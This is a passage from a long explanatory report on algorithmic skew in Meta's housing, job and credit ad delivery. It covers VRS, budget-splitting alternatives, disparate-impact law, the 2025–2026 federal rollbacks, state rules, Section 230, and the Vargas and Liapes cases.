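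The test compared a split budget with VRS, not with an uncorrected campaign. When Corpus and Koenecke split a state agency's budget on Google, the split campaign cost more per impression than the original. Both results can be true, because a split could be cheaper than VRS and still cost more than making no correction. Corpus and Koenecke accept that the split outperformed VRS, but describe that comparison as a lab-designed case.

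Scaling it up to more groups would be harder. Covering every combination of two sexes and Meta's four racial groups would take eight campaigns. Adding six age brackets would raise that to 48, and a $20 budget would leave each with about 42 cents. Large advertisers could afford this, but a landlord with one flat to let probably couldn't.

Housing, job and credit advertisers also can't aim their ads by race themselves, because their targeting is restricted. The researchers could because they had uploaded lists of voters and were advertising other products.

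Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget on the advertiser's behalf. Meta already estimates users' race for VRS and sells tools that divide a campaign's budget automatically. For housing ads, the settlement restricts the targeting options Meta offers advertisers, so its wording doesn't seem to prevent Meta from splitting the budget itself.

But Meta would then have to sort users by sex and estimated race before deciding which campaign could reach them. VRS avoids that because Timmaraju and colleagues designed its model to work without data on which group each user belongs to. A split would also place many people in the wrong racial group, and Meta would need some way to include those whose race it can't estimate.

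The researchers don't present the split as a finished solution. Other options they suggest are requiring Meta to deliver at least as many impressions as it would without VRS, or changing how the auction sets prices so that Meta bears part of the cost. They also propose letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads only, though competition on price could still skew delivery.

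### Meta's response and the limits of outside checks

Meta doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the 2025 study. When Albert asked about VRS in 2023, the company referred him to what it had already published, and Guidehouse declined to comment because of client confidentiality.

Gillmor had told Albert that the auditors should "at least document how big their blind spot is", since the first report didn't give the number of users whose race or sex was unknown. Guidehouse partly addressed this in its October 2024 report, concluding that the impressions Meta left out of the calculation were too few to change whether it met its targets.

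The random noise that Meta adds to its racial totals makes independent checks harder. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta hasn't disclosed how much noise it adds or how often, so if an outside test disagreed with the official figures, Meta could attribute the difference to the noise. They also question whether the noise is needed, because anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can apply the public method for estimating race, and Meta shares the totals only with an auditor who is presumably bound by confidentiality.

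Albert calls for "adversarial audits" by people whom the platforms don't pay. He wants Meta to let researchers create test accounts and collect data from volunteers, and he writes that Meta has shut down such projects. The VRS experiment needed only an ordinary advertiser's account and at most $1,440 in ads for the 36 pairs. An experiment like this can measure the audience only for ads that the researchers place themselves.

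Muhammad Ali, who led the 2019 experiments on Facebook's delivery, praised the engineering behind VRS when he spoke to Albert, but called it a "weird, complex system to fix one tiny, particular issue". He doubted that it would spread far beyond the United States, because it estimates race from American census data. India, for example, has no comparable data for estimating caste from surnames. Meta had just announced that it would launch VRS in Canada, though Austin didn't say how it would estimate race there. Although balancing an audience by sex needs no census data, Albert thought Meta was unlikely to bring the system to Europe. AlgorithmWatch had advertised a truck-driving job in Germany, and Facebook had shown the ad to 4,864 men and 386 women.

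## Who is responsible under disparate-impact law

The 2022 settlement left open whether anyone breaks the law when an optimizer unintentionally keeps a housing ad from one group. Without intent, a claim normally has to rest on disparate impact. The Supreme Court first accepted this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The employer required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests, which disqualified far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to the jobs. In 2015, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* that the Fair Housing Act also allows such claims.

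### The three-step test

HUD set out the test for housing in a 2013 regulation, section 100.500:

1. The plaintiff has to prove that a practice of the defendant causes, or predictably will cause, a disparity between protected groups.
2. The defendant then has to prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

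Congress wrote a similar test for employment into Title VII in 1991. The employer has to show that its practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". At the last step, whether the burden of proof shifts back to the plaintiff depends on the court, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026).

In *Inclusive Communities*, a Dallas non-profit accused Texas of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court allowed this type of claim but required "robust causality", which means the plaintiff must point to a policy of the defendant that caused the racial imbalance. The Court wanted to protect defendants from liability for disparities "they did not create". The trial judge later dismissed the non-profit's case because it had failed to identify such a policy.

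This rule is hard to apply to an ad auction because the audience depends on the platform's predictions, the advertiser's settings, users' past clicks and rivals' bids.

### One housing ad through the test

Suppose a company that rents out apartments in an Ohio city opens its ad to all adults in the area and chooses clicks as the objective. Of the 100,000 eligible users, 30,000 are Black. The ad reaches 5,000 people, of whom 750 are Black. That is 2.5% of eligible Black users, compared with about 6.1% of the other eligible users. If all users are equally active and each person reached sees the ad once, the ad's variance is 15%, above the settlement's 10% threshold.

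These figures show a disparity but not its cause. The plaintiff also has to name a practice, and a single ad may not be enough, since the Court warned that a one-time decision may not be a policy. The plaintiff would be safer challenging a rule that Meta applies to every ad, such as ranking by predicted clicks.

A paired-ad experiment is the best evidence of causation an outsider can offer. If a generic ad with the same settings reaches an audience that is 30% Black, then neither the pool of users nor a general difference in the price of reaching Black users can explain the 15%. Ali and colleagues ran housing ads that provide this kind of evidence. A plaintiff could also demand Meta's records, and an expert could use them to rerun the auctions with the same click prediction for every user. Any skew that disappeared would have come from differences in the predictions.

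Title VII has a provision that helps plaintiffs when the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis. A court may then treat the whole process as one practice. The Fair Housing Act has no equivalent provision.

In a randomized trial, Meta found that its Variance Reduction System (VRS) reduced racial variance in ad delivery. This is limited evidence of causation, because Meta built VRS to correct skew whatever its cause. The trial is more useful at the last step of a disparate-impact case, where the question is whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

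At the second step, Meta would probably argue that relevance is its legitimate interest because users see ads they care about and landlords get more inquiries for their money. The legal and technology scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in their 2016 article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that this kind of defence could often succeed in employment cases. A court may find an employer's model justified if it predicts a legitimate outcome well, even when it is accurate only because it reproduces past inequality.

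Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, argued for a stricter standard in her 2017 article *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*. She wrote that a correlation alone shouldn't justify an employer's model, and that the employer should have to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful. Meta would find this standard hard to meet for a housing ad that it ranks by predicted clicks, because someone who clicks may not want the flat or be able to pay the rent. Meta would need evidence that predicted clicks track serious inquiries for both Black and white users.

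Response rates could also defeat the defence. When the group that sees the ad less often is more likely to click when shown it, as women were in Lambrecht and Tucker's science-careers campaign, the defendant can't easily justify the gap by relevance and has to argue cost instead.

### VRS and budget splits as alternatives

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) looks like a strong candidate for a less discriminatory alternative, because Meta has already built it and used it on housing ads. In tests by Imana and colleagues, it reliably reduced variance by race, but the ads reached about 10% fewer people.

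If the same loss applied to the Ohio ad and the correction were complete, the ad would reach about 4,500 people, of whom about 1,350 would be Black, up from 750. About 1,100 fewer people from other groups would see it. Whether this alternative still serves the defendant's interest depends on whether the defendant is Meta or the landlord. Meta would lose little, since it collects the same budget either way. The landlord would pay more per viewer but can't turn VRS on or off, so it would be odd to demand this alternative from a landlord.

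HUD's regulation requires only that the less discriminatory alternative serve the defendant's interest. A stricter 2020 version would have required it to work equally well without materially greater costs to the defendant. A federal court blocked that version before it took effect, as HUD (2026) recounts in a January proposal. Under the stricter wording, a court might reject VRS as an alternative in a suit against an advertiser but accept it in a suit against Meta.

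A budget split cost less than VRS in the same researchers' tests, but only the platform could split the budget for housing ads. A plaintiff would need to show that the split was both cheaper and less discriminatory.

Another alternative would be to show ads to eligible users at random. This would require no information about race, but it would give up the relevance that Meta claims as its interest.

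### Four views of who should answer

As the platform, Meta decided that ads should compete on total value, and under automatic bidding it sets every quantity in the total-value formula. Only Meta has the predictions, and only Meta can measure an ad's audience by estimated race. In the 2020 article *Manipulating Opportunity*, Kim argued that companies that pass on information about jobs may be liable under Title VII when their algorithms cause discriminatory effects. She preferred regulatory oversight to after-the-fact lawsuits, which she doubted would work well because plaintiffs struggle to detect and prove the harm.

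The 2018 paper *Discrimination in Online Personalization*, by Amit Datta, Anupam Datta and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about job ads on narrower grounds. Some of its authors had earlier found that Google showed ads for high-paying executive jobs far more often to simulated men than to simulated women, but they couldn't tell whether the advertiser, Google, rival advertisers or users' behavior was responsible. In the 2018 paper they argue that a platform acts on its own account when it steers ads towards or away from a protected group without instructions from the advertiser. In their view, the advertiser's neutrality makes the platform's position worse, because the platform can then lose its legal immunity for other people's content.

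A landlord or employer who advertises chooses the platform and the ad's objective and image, and benefits from cheaper clicks. Duke Power didn't write the aptitude tests it used, yet the Supreme Court held it responsible for their effects. An advertiser who lets Meta choose the audience could be in the same position. HUD took this view of lenders in April 2024 guidance. *HUD Issues Guidance on Digital Advertising* (Ivey, 2024) reports that the department cautioned lenders that they could violate the Fair Housing Act by relying on a platform that uses artificial intelligence to place ads.

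One weakness in the comparison with Duke Power is that an employer can see who fails its test, while an advertiser on Facebook gets no figures by race and can't correct the delivery. The advertiser's main remedy is to advertise elsewhere as well. It seems reasonable to expect that of a large property company, but harsh to hold a landlord with one flat liable for not doing so.

One position is that neither Meta nor the employer is responsible, because users decide what to click and rival advertisers decide what to bid. If a job ad reaches fewer women because clothing retailers pay more to reach them, neither Meta nor the employer created the disparity, and under *Inclusive Communities* defendants aren't liable for disparities they didn't create. Showing people ads they are likely to respond to is also a legitimate aim, which magazines have long pursued.

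This argument is stronger for price than for clicks. A rival's bid is an outside cause, though it keeps a job ad from being shown only because Meta gives the slot to the ad with the highest value. *Griggs* is a problem for the argument about clicks. In that case, segregated schooling helped to explain why fewer Black workers had diplomas. Duke Power hadn't run the schools, but it chose to require diplomas, which turned that difference into lost jobs. Meta's ranking rule can likewise turn a modest difference in predicted clicks into a large difference in who sees an ad.

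In an executive order on 23 April 2025, President Trump adopted the position that the statutes should not reach unintended effects. The order describes disparate-impact liability as creating a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever outcomes differ, even when everyone had an equal chance. On this view, defendants then protect themselves by managing outcomes according to race, which civil rights law was supposed to end. VRS is a good example for this side. To resolve a claim that its system treated races differently, Meta had to estimate its users' race and steer ads until the racial mix of the audience matched a target.

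The claim about a presumption doesn't fit the three-step test, which lets a defendant keep a practice that causes a disparity if it is justified and no better alternative exists. HUD repeats the claim in its January proposal, but acknowledges there that its regulation permits practices with a "legally sufficient justification". The concern about incentives is more serious, because a cautious company may balance its results across groups to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win.

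But if the law required intent, very little of it would apply to ad delivery. A company could exclude sex and race from a model's inputs, learn from its own tests that the model still sorted people by both, and keep using it. Opponents of the change in credit law told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt complex automated systems. Supporters replied, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that the ban on intentional discrimination already covers a creditor who deliberately uses a proxy. That reply covers only deliberate proxies, and most proxies in the models that select audiences arise without anyone choosing them.

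When predictions cause the skew, the case against the platform seems the strongest of these positions, because the platform makes the predictions and can change how it uses them. When price causes the skew, it is harder to hold anyone responsible.

### Contracts between Meta and advertisers

Meta's contracts put more of the risk on advertisers. Its revised commercial terms, in effect since 30 October 2026, make advertisers "solely responsible" for what Meta's AI creates or changes in their ads, including through features that Meta itself turns on. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, bases this reading on the trade magazine Adweek and cautions that his publication, PPC Land, couldn't check the quoted passages. Advertisers had already agreed to indemnify Meta against third-party claims, meaning they would cover its losses.

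The new section covers the content of ads, not their delivery, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the people pictured in an ad affect who sees it. If Meta's software added a generated image of a white family to a landlord's ad, the image could change who sees the ad, and the terms would make the landlord responsible for the image.

Contract terms between an advertiser and a platform don't bind a home seeker or government agency that didn't sign them. The terms can affect only who ultimately pays, and they may not do even that, since at least one federal appeals court has refused to let a defendant use an indemnity to pass on its liability under the Fair Housing Act.

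### Whom each statute covers

A party that caused the skew can be liable only if the relevant statute covers it, and the three main statutes differ in which parties they cover.

| Statute | Who must not discriminate | Status of disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Anyone who makes a home "unavailable"; for home loans, businesses that deal in them | Accepted by the Supreme Court in 2015 |
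| Title VII | Employers, employment agencies and unions | In the statute since 1991 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditors | Never settled by the Supreme Court; rejected by the CFPB |

The Fair Housing Act is the broadest of the relevant laws. Its main provision forbids making a home unavailable because of a protected trait and doesn't limit the ban to landlords or sellers. Courts have applied it to city zoning decisions. A plaintiff would argue that an ad platform makes homes unavailable to people by hiding them. Meta would answer that the home is still for rent and that anyone can find the ad by searching, which its settlements required it to allow. A separate provision covers publishers and forbids any housing ad that "indicates" a preference based on a protected trait. A neutral ad doesn't indicate a preference by itself, so a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that the choice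 of audience is part of the ad's message.

Title VII clearly covers the employer, but the provision most often used for disparate impact protects its "employees or applicants", and a woman who never saw the ad is neither. Title VII covers the platform only if it is an employment agency, which the statute defines as anyone who regularly undertakes to procure employees for an employer, paid or not. In the 1970s, courts held that newspapers didn't become employment agencies by printing job ads, but newspapers, unlike ad platforms, don't decide which of their readers see each ad. LinkedIn, whose business includes matching people to jobs, would probably fit the definition better than Facebook.

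The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the narrowest of these laws because it only prohibits a "creditor" from discriminating against an "applicant". A bank that advertises a loan is a creditor but may have no control over who sees the ad, while Meta controls delivery but doesn't lend. Regulation B, which implements the Act, extends the term "creditor" for some purposes to people who regularly refer applicants to creditors. A plaintiff could argue that this covers an ad platform, though showing an ad differs from referring an applicant.

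Regulation B also forbids creditors to discourage people from applying. The CFPB's 2026 amendments make this provision much less useful against skewed delivery. The bureau decided that statements encouraging one group to apply do not discourage people outside the intended audience. Under the new rule, a bank whose loan ad invites men to apply and reaches almost no women has therefore not discouraged women from applying.

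Mortgages are an exception to this gap. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision addressed its lending provision too. A lender can therefore still face a disparate-impact claim over a skewed mortgage ad, even though a skewed car loan ad may not lead to one.

None of the three statutes covers ads for colleges. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, which includes most colleges, but private plaintiffs can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. The Education Department could also apply a disparate-impact standard until it rescinded its rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

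### When a proxy becomes disparate treatment

A plaintiff who can prove disparate treatment avoids most of these difficulties, since relevance and cost are then much weaker defences. The clearest case would be a delivery model that takes a user's sex as an input and shows a housing ad less often to women because of it. The model's accuracy wouldn't excuse this. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a pension plan that charged women more because they live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Court held that the law protects individuals.

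A model that never receives a user's sex but infers something close to it from clicks and page visits is harder to classify. Barocas and Selbst use the term *masking* for the deliberate use of such data to hide discrimination, which is disparate treatment. They distinguish this from the ordinary case, in which the model finds the pattern without anyone having chosen the clicks for what they reveal about sex. Existing law would usually treat that result as disparate impact.

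A company that learns its model delivers ads unevenly across groups, and keeps using it, doesn't necessarily intend to discriminate. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men, the Supreme Court held that proving intent required showing that the state acted "because of" the effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. That was a constitutional case, but courts often reason similarly under civil rights statutes. Meta's acknowledgment in 2023 that people's activity can affect how ads reach different groups therefore doesn't prove intent. Evidence that Meta had found and rejected an equally profitable way to remove the skew would be stronger, since a court might then ask what the company was trying to preserve.

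### Whether correcting by estimated race is lawful

The distinction between finding a proxy and choosing one creates a problem for VRS. When a click model sorts users by race, no one intended it to. But VRS uses a similar summary of users' behavior because it carries information about sex and race, and Meta's stated purpose is to change the mix of both among the people who see an ad. Under the proxy test, VRS therefore looks more deliberate than the skew it corrects. A white user who misses a housing ad because VRS lowered the bid could argue that race was the reason.

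HUD has recently shown some sympathy for claims by members of majority groups. In a September 2025 memo on enforcement, it said that the Fair Housing Act protects everyone equally, not only minorities, according to the National Association of Realtors' *HUD withdraws fair housing guidance documents*. That reading is fairly conventional, but it matters more to a company that adjusts ads by estimated race.

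Kim defended some corrections of this kind in her 2022 article *Race-Aware Algorithms*. She argued that designers can take race into account in many ways, and that the first question should be whether a particular method discriminates against anyone. Checking a model for racial bias, or collecting better data on a group it serves badly, doesn't deprive other people of anything they were entitled to. Only a method that discriminates needs the special justification that courts demand for affirmative action.

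Meta could use her argument to say that VRS removes a distortion. VRS aims to match the mix of people whom the advertiser made eligible, so it gives no group more than its share of that audience, and no user has a right to see a particular ad. The VRS model also never receives an individual's race. This argument is weaker when the imbalance has another cause, because VRS corrects it regardless. If white users really are more interested in a flat, VRS still moves impressions away from them, which is harder to describe as removing a distortion.

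In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion test because white firefighters had done much better than Black ones. Under employment law, an employer may take a race-conscious step like this only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Barocas and Selbst noted that this could discourage employers from correcting a model after learning its results. Redesigning the model in advance is safer. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) falls between the two, because Meta designed it in advance but it reacts to the racial results of each ad while the ad is running.

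Federal agencies now use the same reasoning against disparate-impact law. In August, HUD (2026) proposed removing disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules, arguing that it pushes organizations into "racial balancing" and that the usual racial categories are arbitrary. VRS is open to both criticisms because it has numerical targets and uses four groups. The Justice Department negotiated those targets in January 2023, but less than three years later it warned that disparate-impact rules coerce organizations into treating racial groups differently (Department of Justice, 2025).

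The constitutional part of this objection applies to governments, and Meta is a private company. The constitutional argument had some force while a court order required VRS, but if Meta still runs the system voluntarily, a challenger would have to rely on the civil rights statutes. Nobody asked the court that approved the settlement to decide whether white or male users could sue over the correction.

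Estimating race only to measure an ad's audience is probably the legally safest use of race estimates, because it changes nothing for any user. A budget split looks riskier than VRS, because Meta would have to sort users by race first. Switching off click predictions for housing ads would avoid using race at all. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court favored this kind of remedy when it told judges to remove the offending practice and to prefer race-neutral means. The legally safest remedies may be less effective than VRS at producing a balanced audience.

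### The federal withdrawal

In the April 2025 order, the President made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. He also told the Justice Department and the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to review their existing cases. The agencies' later actions differ considerably in legal force and in how much they affect advertising.

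| Date | Action | Status | Effect on ad delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | HUD withdraws its guidance on digital advertising | Complete | Removes advice, not legal duties |
| December 2025 | Justice Department removes disparate impact from its Title VI rules | Final | Little; covers recipients of the department's funds |
| January 2026 | HUD proposes to delete section 100.500 | Still a proposal in August 2026 | Would remove the written test for housing, not the claim |
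| April 2026 | CFPB removes the effects test from Regulation B | In force since 21 July 2026 | Direct, for credit ads |

HUD's guidance had been the clearest official statement on the subject. It covered both advertisers and online platforms, and a HUD official quoted in National Mortgage News' *HUD releases guidance on risk in using AI for advertising* told both that the Fair Housing Act applied when algorithms handled the advertising. The guidance warned that targeted ads could unlawfully exclude protected groups even when nobody intended it, according to *HUD withdraws eight fair housing notices*, a summary by NAHRO, an association of housing officials. HUD withdrew the guidance less than 17 months after issuing it, effective 17 September 2025, but didn't publish the formal notice until April 2026. That notice, HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance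 Documents* (2026), adds that conduct violating the text of the Act is still subject to enforcement.

HUD had apparently not finalized its January proposal by early December, though the proposal is easy to mistake for a completed repeal, partly because of headlines like Nixon Peabody's. In August, HUD still called it a proposal and opened another 60 days of comments on the Title VI changes it wanted to add. HUD doesn't claim that disparate-impact suits are invalid but wants to leave the question to the courts, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD proposes to rescind Fair Housing Act disparate impact regulations* (2026) points out.

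If HUD deletes section 100.500, courts will rely on *Inclusive Communities* and their own earlier decisions. Plaintiffs would lose a clear statement of who has to prove what, which matters most at the third step. The loss may be small, because under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges already don't have to defer to HUD's reading of the statute.

*Loper Bright* also weakens the CFPB's new rule, since judges needn't defer to the bureau either. The Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in statutes that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act with its phrase "make unavailable", and the bureau argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such language. The rule's opponents rely partly on a 1976 Senate report, which said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide.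 The bureau considers the report insufficient without supporting words in the statute. The current Supreme Court usually gives text more weight than committee reports, so the bureau has a reasonable chance of winning.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed the change. Before the rule took effect, the bureau told Congress that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) gives emails and other documents as examples of such evidence, but an ad delivery algorithm that finds its own proxies is unlikely to produce any.

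### Private suits and state law

Disparate-impact statutes remain in force even if an agency stops bringing cases under them. A person who believes that skewed delivery violated the Fair Housing Act can still sue within two years, as HUD confirmed when it withdrew its guidance. Title VII plaintiffs must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can go to court even if the agency declines to act. Private plaintiffs still face other obstacles, such as having to show a personal injury from an ad they never saw.

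Money is one obstacle to bringing these cases. Proving causation takes experiments or access to Meta's records, and a Title VII plaintiff who proves only disparate impact can't collect compensatory or punitive damages. Much of the work in housing therefore falls to non-profit groups, which handle most complaints. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* counts 20,805 complaints processed by these groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The Alliance says the groups are struggling partly because the administration tried to cut their federal funding, which forced some to close temporarily. The Alliance has an interest in that funding, but when fewer people are available to take complaints, a drop in complaints is weak evidence that discrimination fell.

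The Alliance is also the lead plaintiff in a suit against the CFPB's rule. The plaintiffs filed the suit in May 2026 but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, so lenders have operated under it since July. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court.

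State law may matter more in the next few years. In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, jointly issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office). They maintain that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute, and say they will keep enforcing laws against unjustified disparate impact. The guidance creates no new duties, and its opening pages cover civil rights law in general rather than advertising.

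Some state rules address ad delivery more directly. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated systems that direct job ads to targeted groups. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use artificial intelligence in recruitment if the effect is discriminatory, and separately forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Both apply mainly to employers, so they shift legal risk towards the advertiser even though the platform controls delivery.

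The federal government could still try to block state laws. In his 2025 order, the President told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state rules that impose disparate-impact liability. That would be hard to show for housing and employment, because the Fair Housing Act and Title VII both allow for state law and, as the Supreme Court reads them, impose disparate-impact liability themselves.

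## What courts and equality bodies have ruled

No US court appears to have decided, after weighing evidence, whether a platform breaks the law when its delivery algorithm skews an ad's audience. Judges have mostly ruled on whether a lawsuit may go ahead. At that stage they assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. An experiment can make an allegation more plausible, but the judge doesn't examine the experiment itself. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France, however, have found that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminates by sex.

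Some of the best-known US rulings are mainly about targeting menus. *Vargas v. Facebook* and *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto* concern targeting, while *Liapes v. Facebook* concerns both targeting and delivery. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* and the two European decisions concern delivery alone.

### Section 230 and whose conduct delivery is

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a landlord's ad says "no children", both the landlord and a newspaper that prints the ad can be liable under the Fair Housing Act, but a website that posts the same ad usually can't be. In 2008, a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that Section 230 protected Craigslist from liability for discriminatory housing ads that its users posted.

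Under the three-part test that courts commonly apply, a defendant is immune if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. Meta clearly runs an online service, and the advertiser normally supplies the ad. The dispute is over whether choosing the ad's audience is part of publishing the advertiser's information or is Meta's own conduct.

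Two federal appeals court rulings support Meta's argument that choosing who sees an ad is publishing. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the appeals court in New York ruled that Facebook was acting as a publisher when its algorithms showed users posts by the militant group Hamas. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, took a similar view in *M.P. v. Meta* in February 2025. The plaintiff alleged that Facebook had recommended extremist material to the man who murdered her father and eight other people at a church in Charleston. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. TikTok had recommended a video of a choking challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it.

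None of these cases concerned ads or discrimination, and in all three the recommended material was itself harmful. A lumber company's job ad contains nothing unlawful, and the objection is that some people never see it. If a court ignores the platform's choice of audience, no violation remains to attribute to the advertiser. Meta can reply that leaving material out is as much an editor's job as including it.

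### *Vargas* and the targeting menus

Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, looked for a new home between August 2018 and April 2019. She alleges that her Facebook Marketplace searches for housing in Manhattan returned no housing ads. In early 2019, she and a white friend sat side by side and ran the same search, and the friend received more ads for places that suited Vargas. She and four other plaintiffs blamed Facebook's targeting tools, which at the time let housing advertisers exclude groups such as women and parents.

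Judge William Orrick dismissed the case in August 2021. He wrote that using the tools was "neither mandated nor inherently discriminatory" (quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Discrimination Claims Over Former Ad-Targeting Options*) and ruled that Section 230 protected Facebook. He also found that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, because they hadn't alleged that suitable housing was available and advertised on Facebook when they searched. The law professor Goldman (2021) wrote in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads* that "anything could happen" on appeal.

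In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges reversed the lower court on both points. They decided that the plaintiffs were challenging Facebook as a "co-developer" of content. Facebook had created the categories, decided which users belonged in them, and given housing advertisers menus for excluding those users. The judges compared this with a 2008 case about Roommates.com, which made people looking for housing state their sex and sexual orientation and let others choose housemates on that basis.

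Facebook argued that its tools were different because users didn't have to state every trait, advertisers didn't have to exclude anyone, and the same tools served advertisers of every kind. The majority thought that inferring traits by algorithm made Facebook more of a developer than Roommates.com, since Facebook could reveal to advertisers what a user had never meant to disclose. They also pointed to the allegation that Facebook promoted the tools to housing advertisers with "success stories" from real estate companies. They did not think a "patently discriminatory tool" became neutral because other advertisers could use it too.

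This reasoning fits delivery only in part. A menu option for excluding women is discriminatory on its face, whereas a delivery model may contain nothing that refers to women. But when delivery causes the exclusion, no advertiser chose it, so the platform cannot blame anyone else. The majority mentioned an "ad-delivery algorithm" in explaining why Vargas could sue, but their Section 230 analysis concerns the menus and categories.

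*Vargas* is also a weak precedent because the judges issued it as an unpublished memorandum, which doesn't bind later courts. It still worried lawyers who defend platforms. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that it had introduced "meaningful ambiguity" about when platforms are liable for what their users post. In *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling*, Goldman objected that the word "co-developer" could lead to many other exceptions. He notes in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, a post about a later case over scam ads on Facebook, that older rulings had protected platforms that carried fraudulent ads.

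### *Liapes* and intentional discrimination

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user in California, wanted life insurance. She sued Facebook in state court under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which entitles everyone to full and equal service from businesses. She named several ads that she had never received. Advertisers had limited one of them to people aged 25 to 45 and two to men. But she also alleged that Facebook's delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when the advertiser hadn't limited either.

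The Unruh Act normally reaches only intentional discrimination, so an unequal result from a neutral rule isn't enough. The trial judge dismissed the case partly for that reason and partly because of Section 230. He disregarded Liapes's allegation that the algorithm expressly used age and gender to get more clicks. He thought it contradicted her first complaint, in which she said the algorithm's purpose was to serve advertisers' goals. The two statements seem compatible, since a model can use a person's gender to help find people who will click.

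In September 2023, the California Court of Appeal revived the case. Facebook required users to state their age and gender, and advertisers to set an age range and gender for each audience, although the default included all adults. In its training materials, Facebook encouraged advertisers to narrow that default, suggesting in one passage that an advertiser whose customers were mostly women might "reach women and exclude men". The judges concluded that designing and using tools that expressly distinguished people by age and gender could be intentional discrimination.

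The California appeals court also held Facebook responsible because it kept the power to approve each ad and send it out, according to Mondaq's *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue*. The court said tools such as Lookalike Audiences "are not facially neutral", so Liapes could claim intentional discrimination. It also rejected Facebook's Section 230 defence. ACLU's *California's Court of Appeals Rules That Meta Can't Evade Liability* adds that Liapes could proceed with claims about both targeting and delivery, and with a claim that Facebook had aided discrimination by advertisers. The court published its decision, so it carries more weight in California than the unpublished *Vargas* memorandum does in federal courts.

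How much *Liapes* helps plaintiffs challenge ad delivery depends on what data the algorithm uses. Liapes alleged that it used age and gender directly. If Meta's records showed that it used only clicks and page visits, her delivery claim would look much more like a claim of disparate impact, which the Unruh Act usually doesn't cover.

Meta asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision. The technology trade group NetChoice supported the request and warned that the ruling effectively banned demographic targeting, according to MediaPost's *Recent Ruling Against Meta Threatens Ad Targeting, Tech Industry Warns*. In a separate letter, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2023) argued that with so many ads and auctions, some correlation between delivery and protected traits is "likely inevitable even absent purposeful exclusions". It feared that plaintiffs would use such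 correlations as evidence of intent.

That is a reasonable objection to a lawsuit over one lopsided audience. It is weaker against a repeated paired-ad experiment, which can show that a difference between two ads' audiences isn't due to who happened to be online, although it can't show that anyone intended the difference. Goldman (2023) made a different criticism in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* He thought it strange to treat an insurance ad aimed at particular ages as arbitrary discrimination, since life insurers routinely charge different prices by age and gender. He also found it implausible that someone would shop for insurance by waiting for ads to appear on Facebook.

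### Proving an injury from an ad you never saw

A plaintiff in federal court needs *standing*, meaning she must have suffered a concrete and personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Skewed delivery makes standing unusually hard to show because the person it harms doesn't know which ads she wasn't shown.

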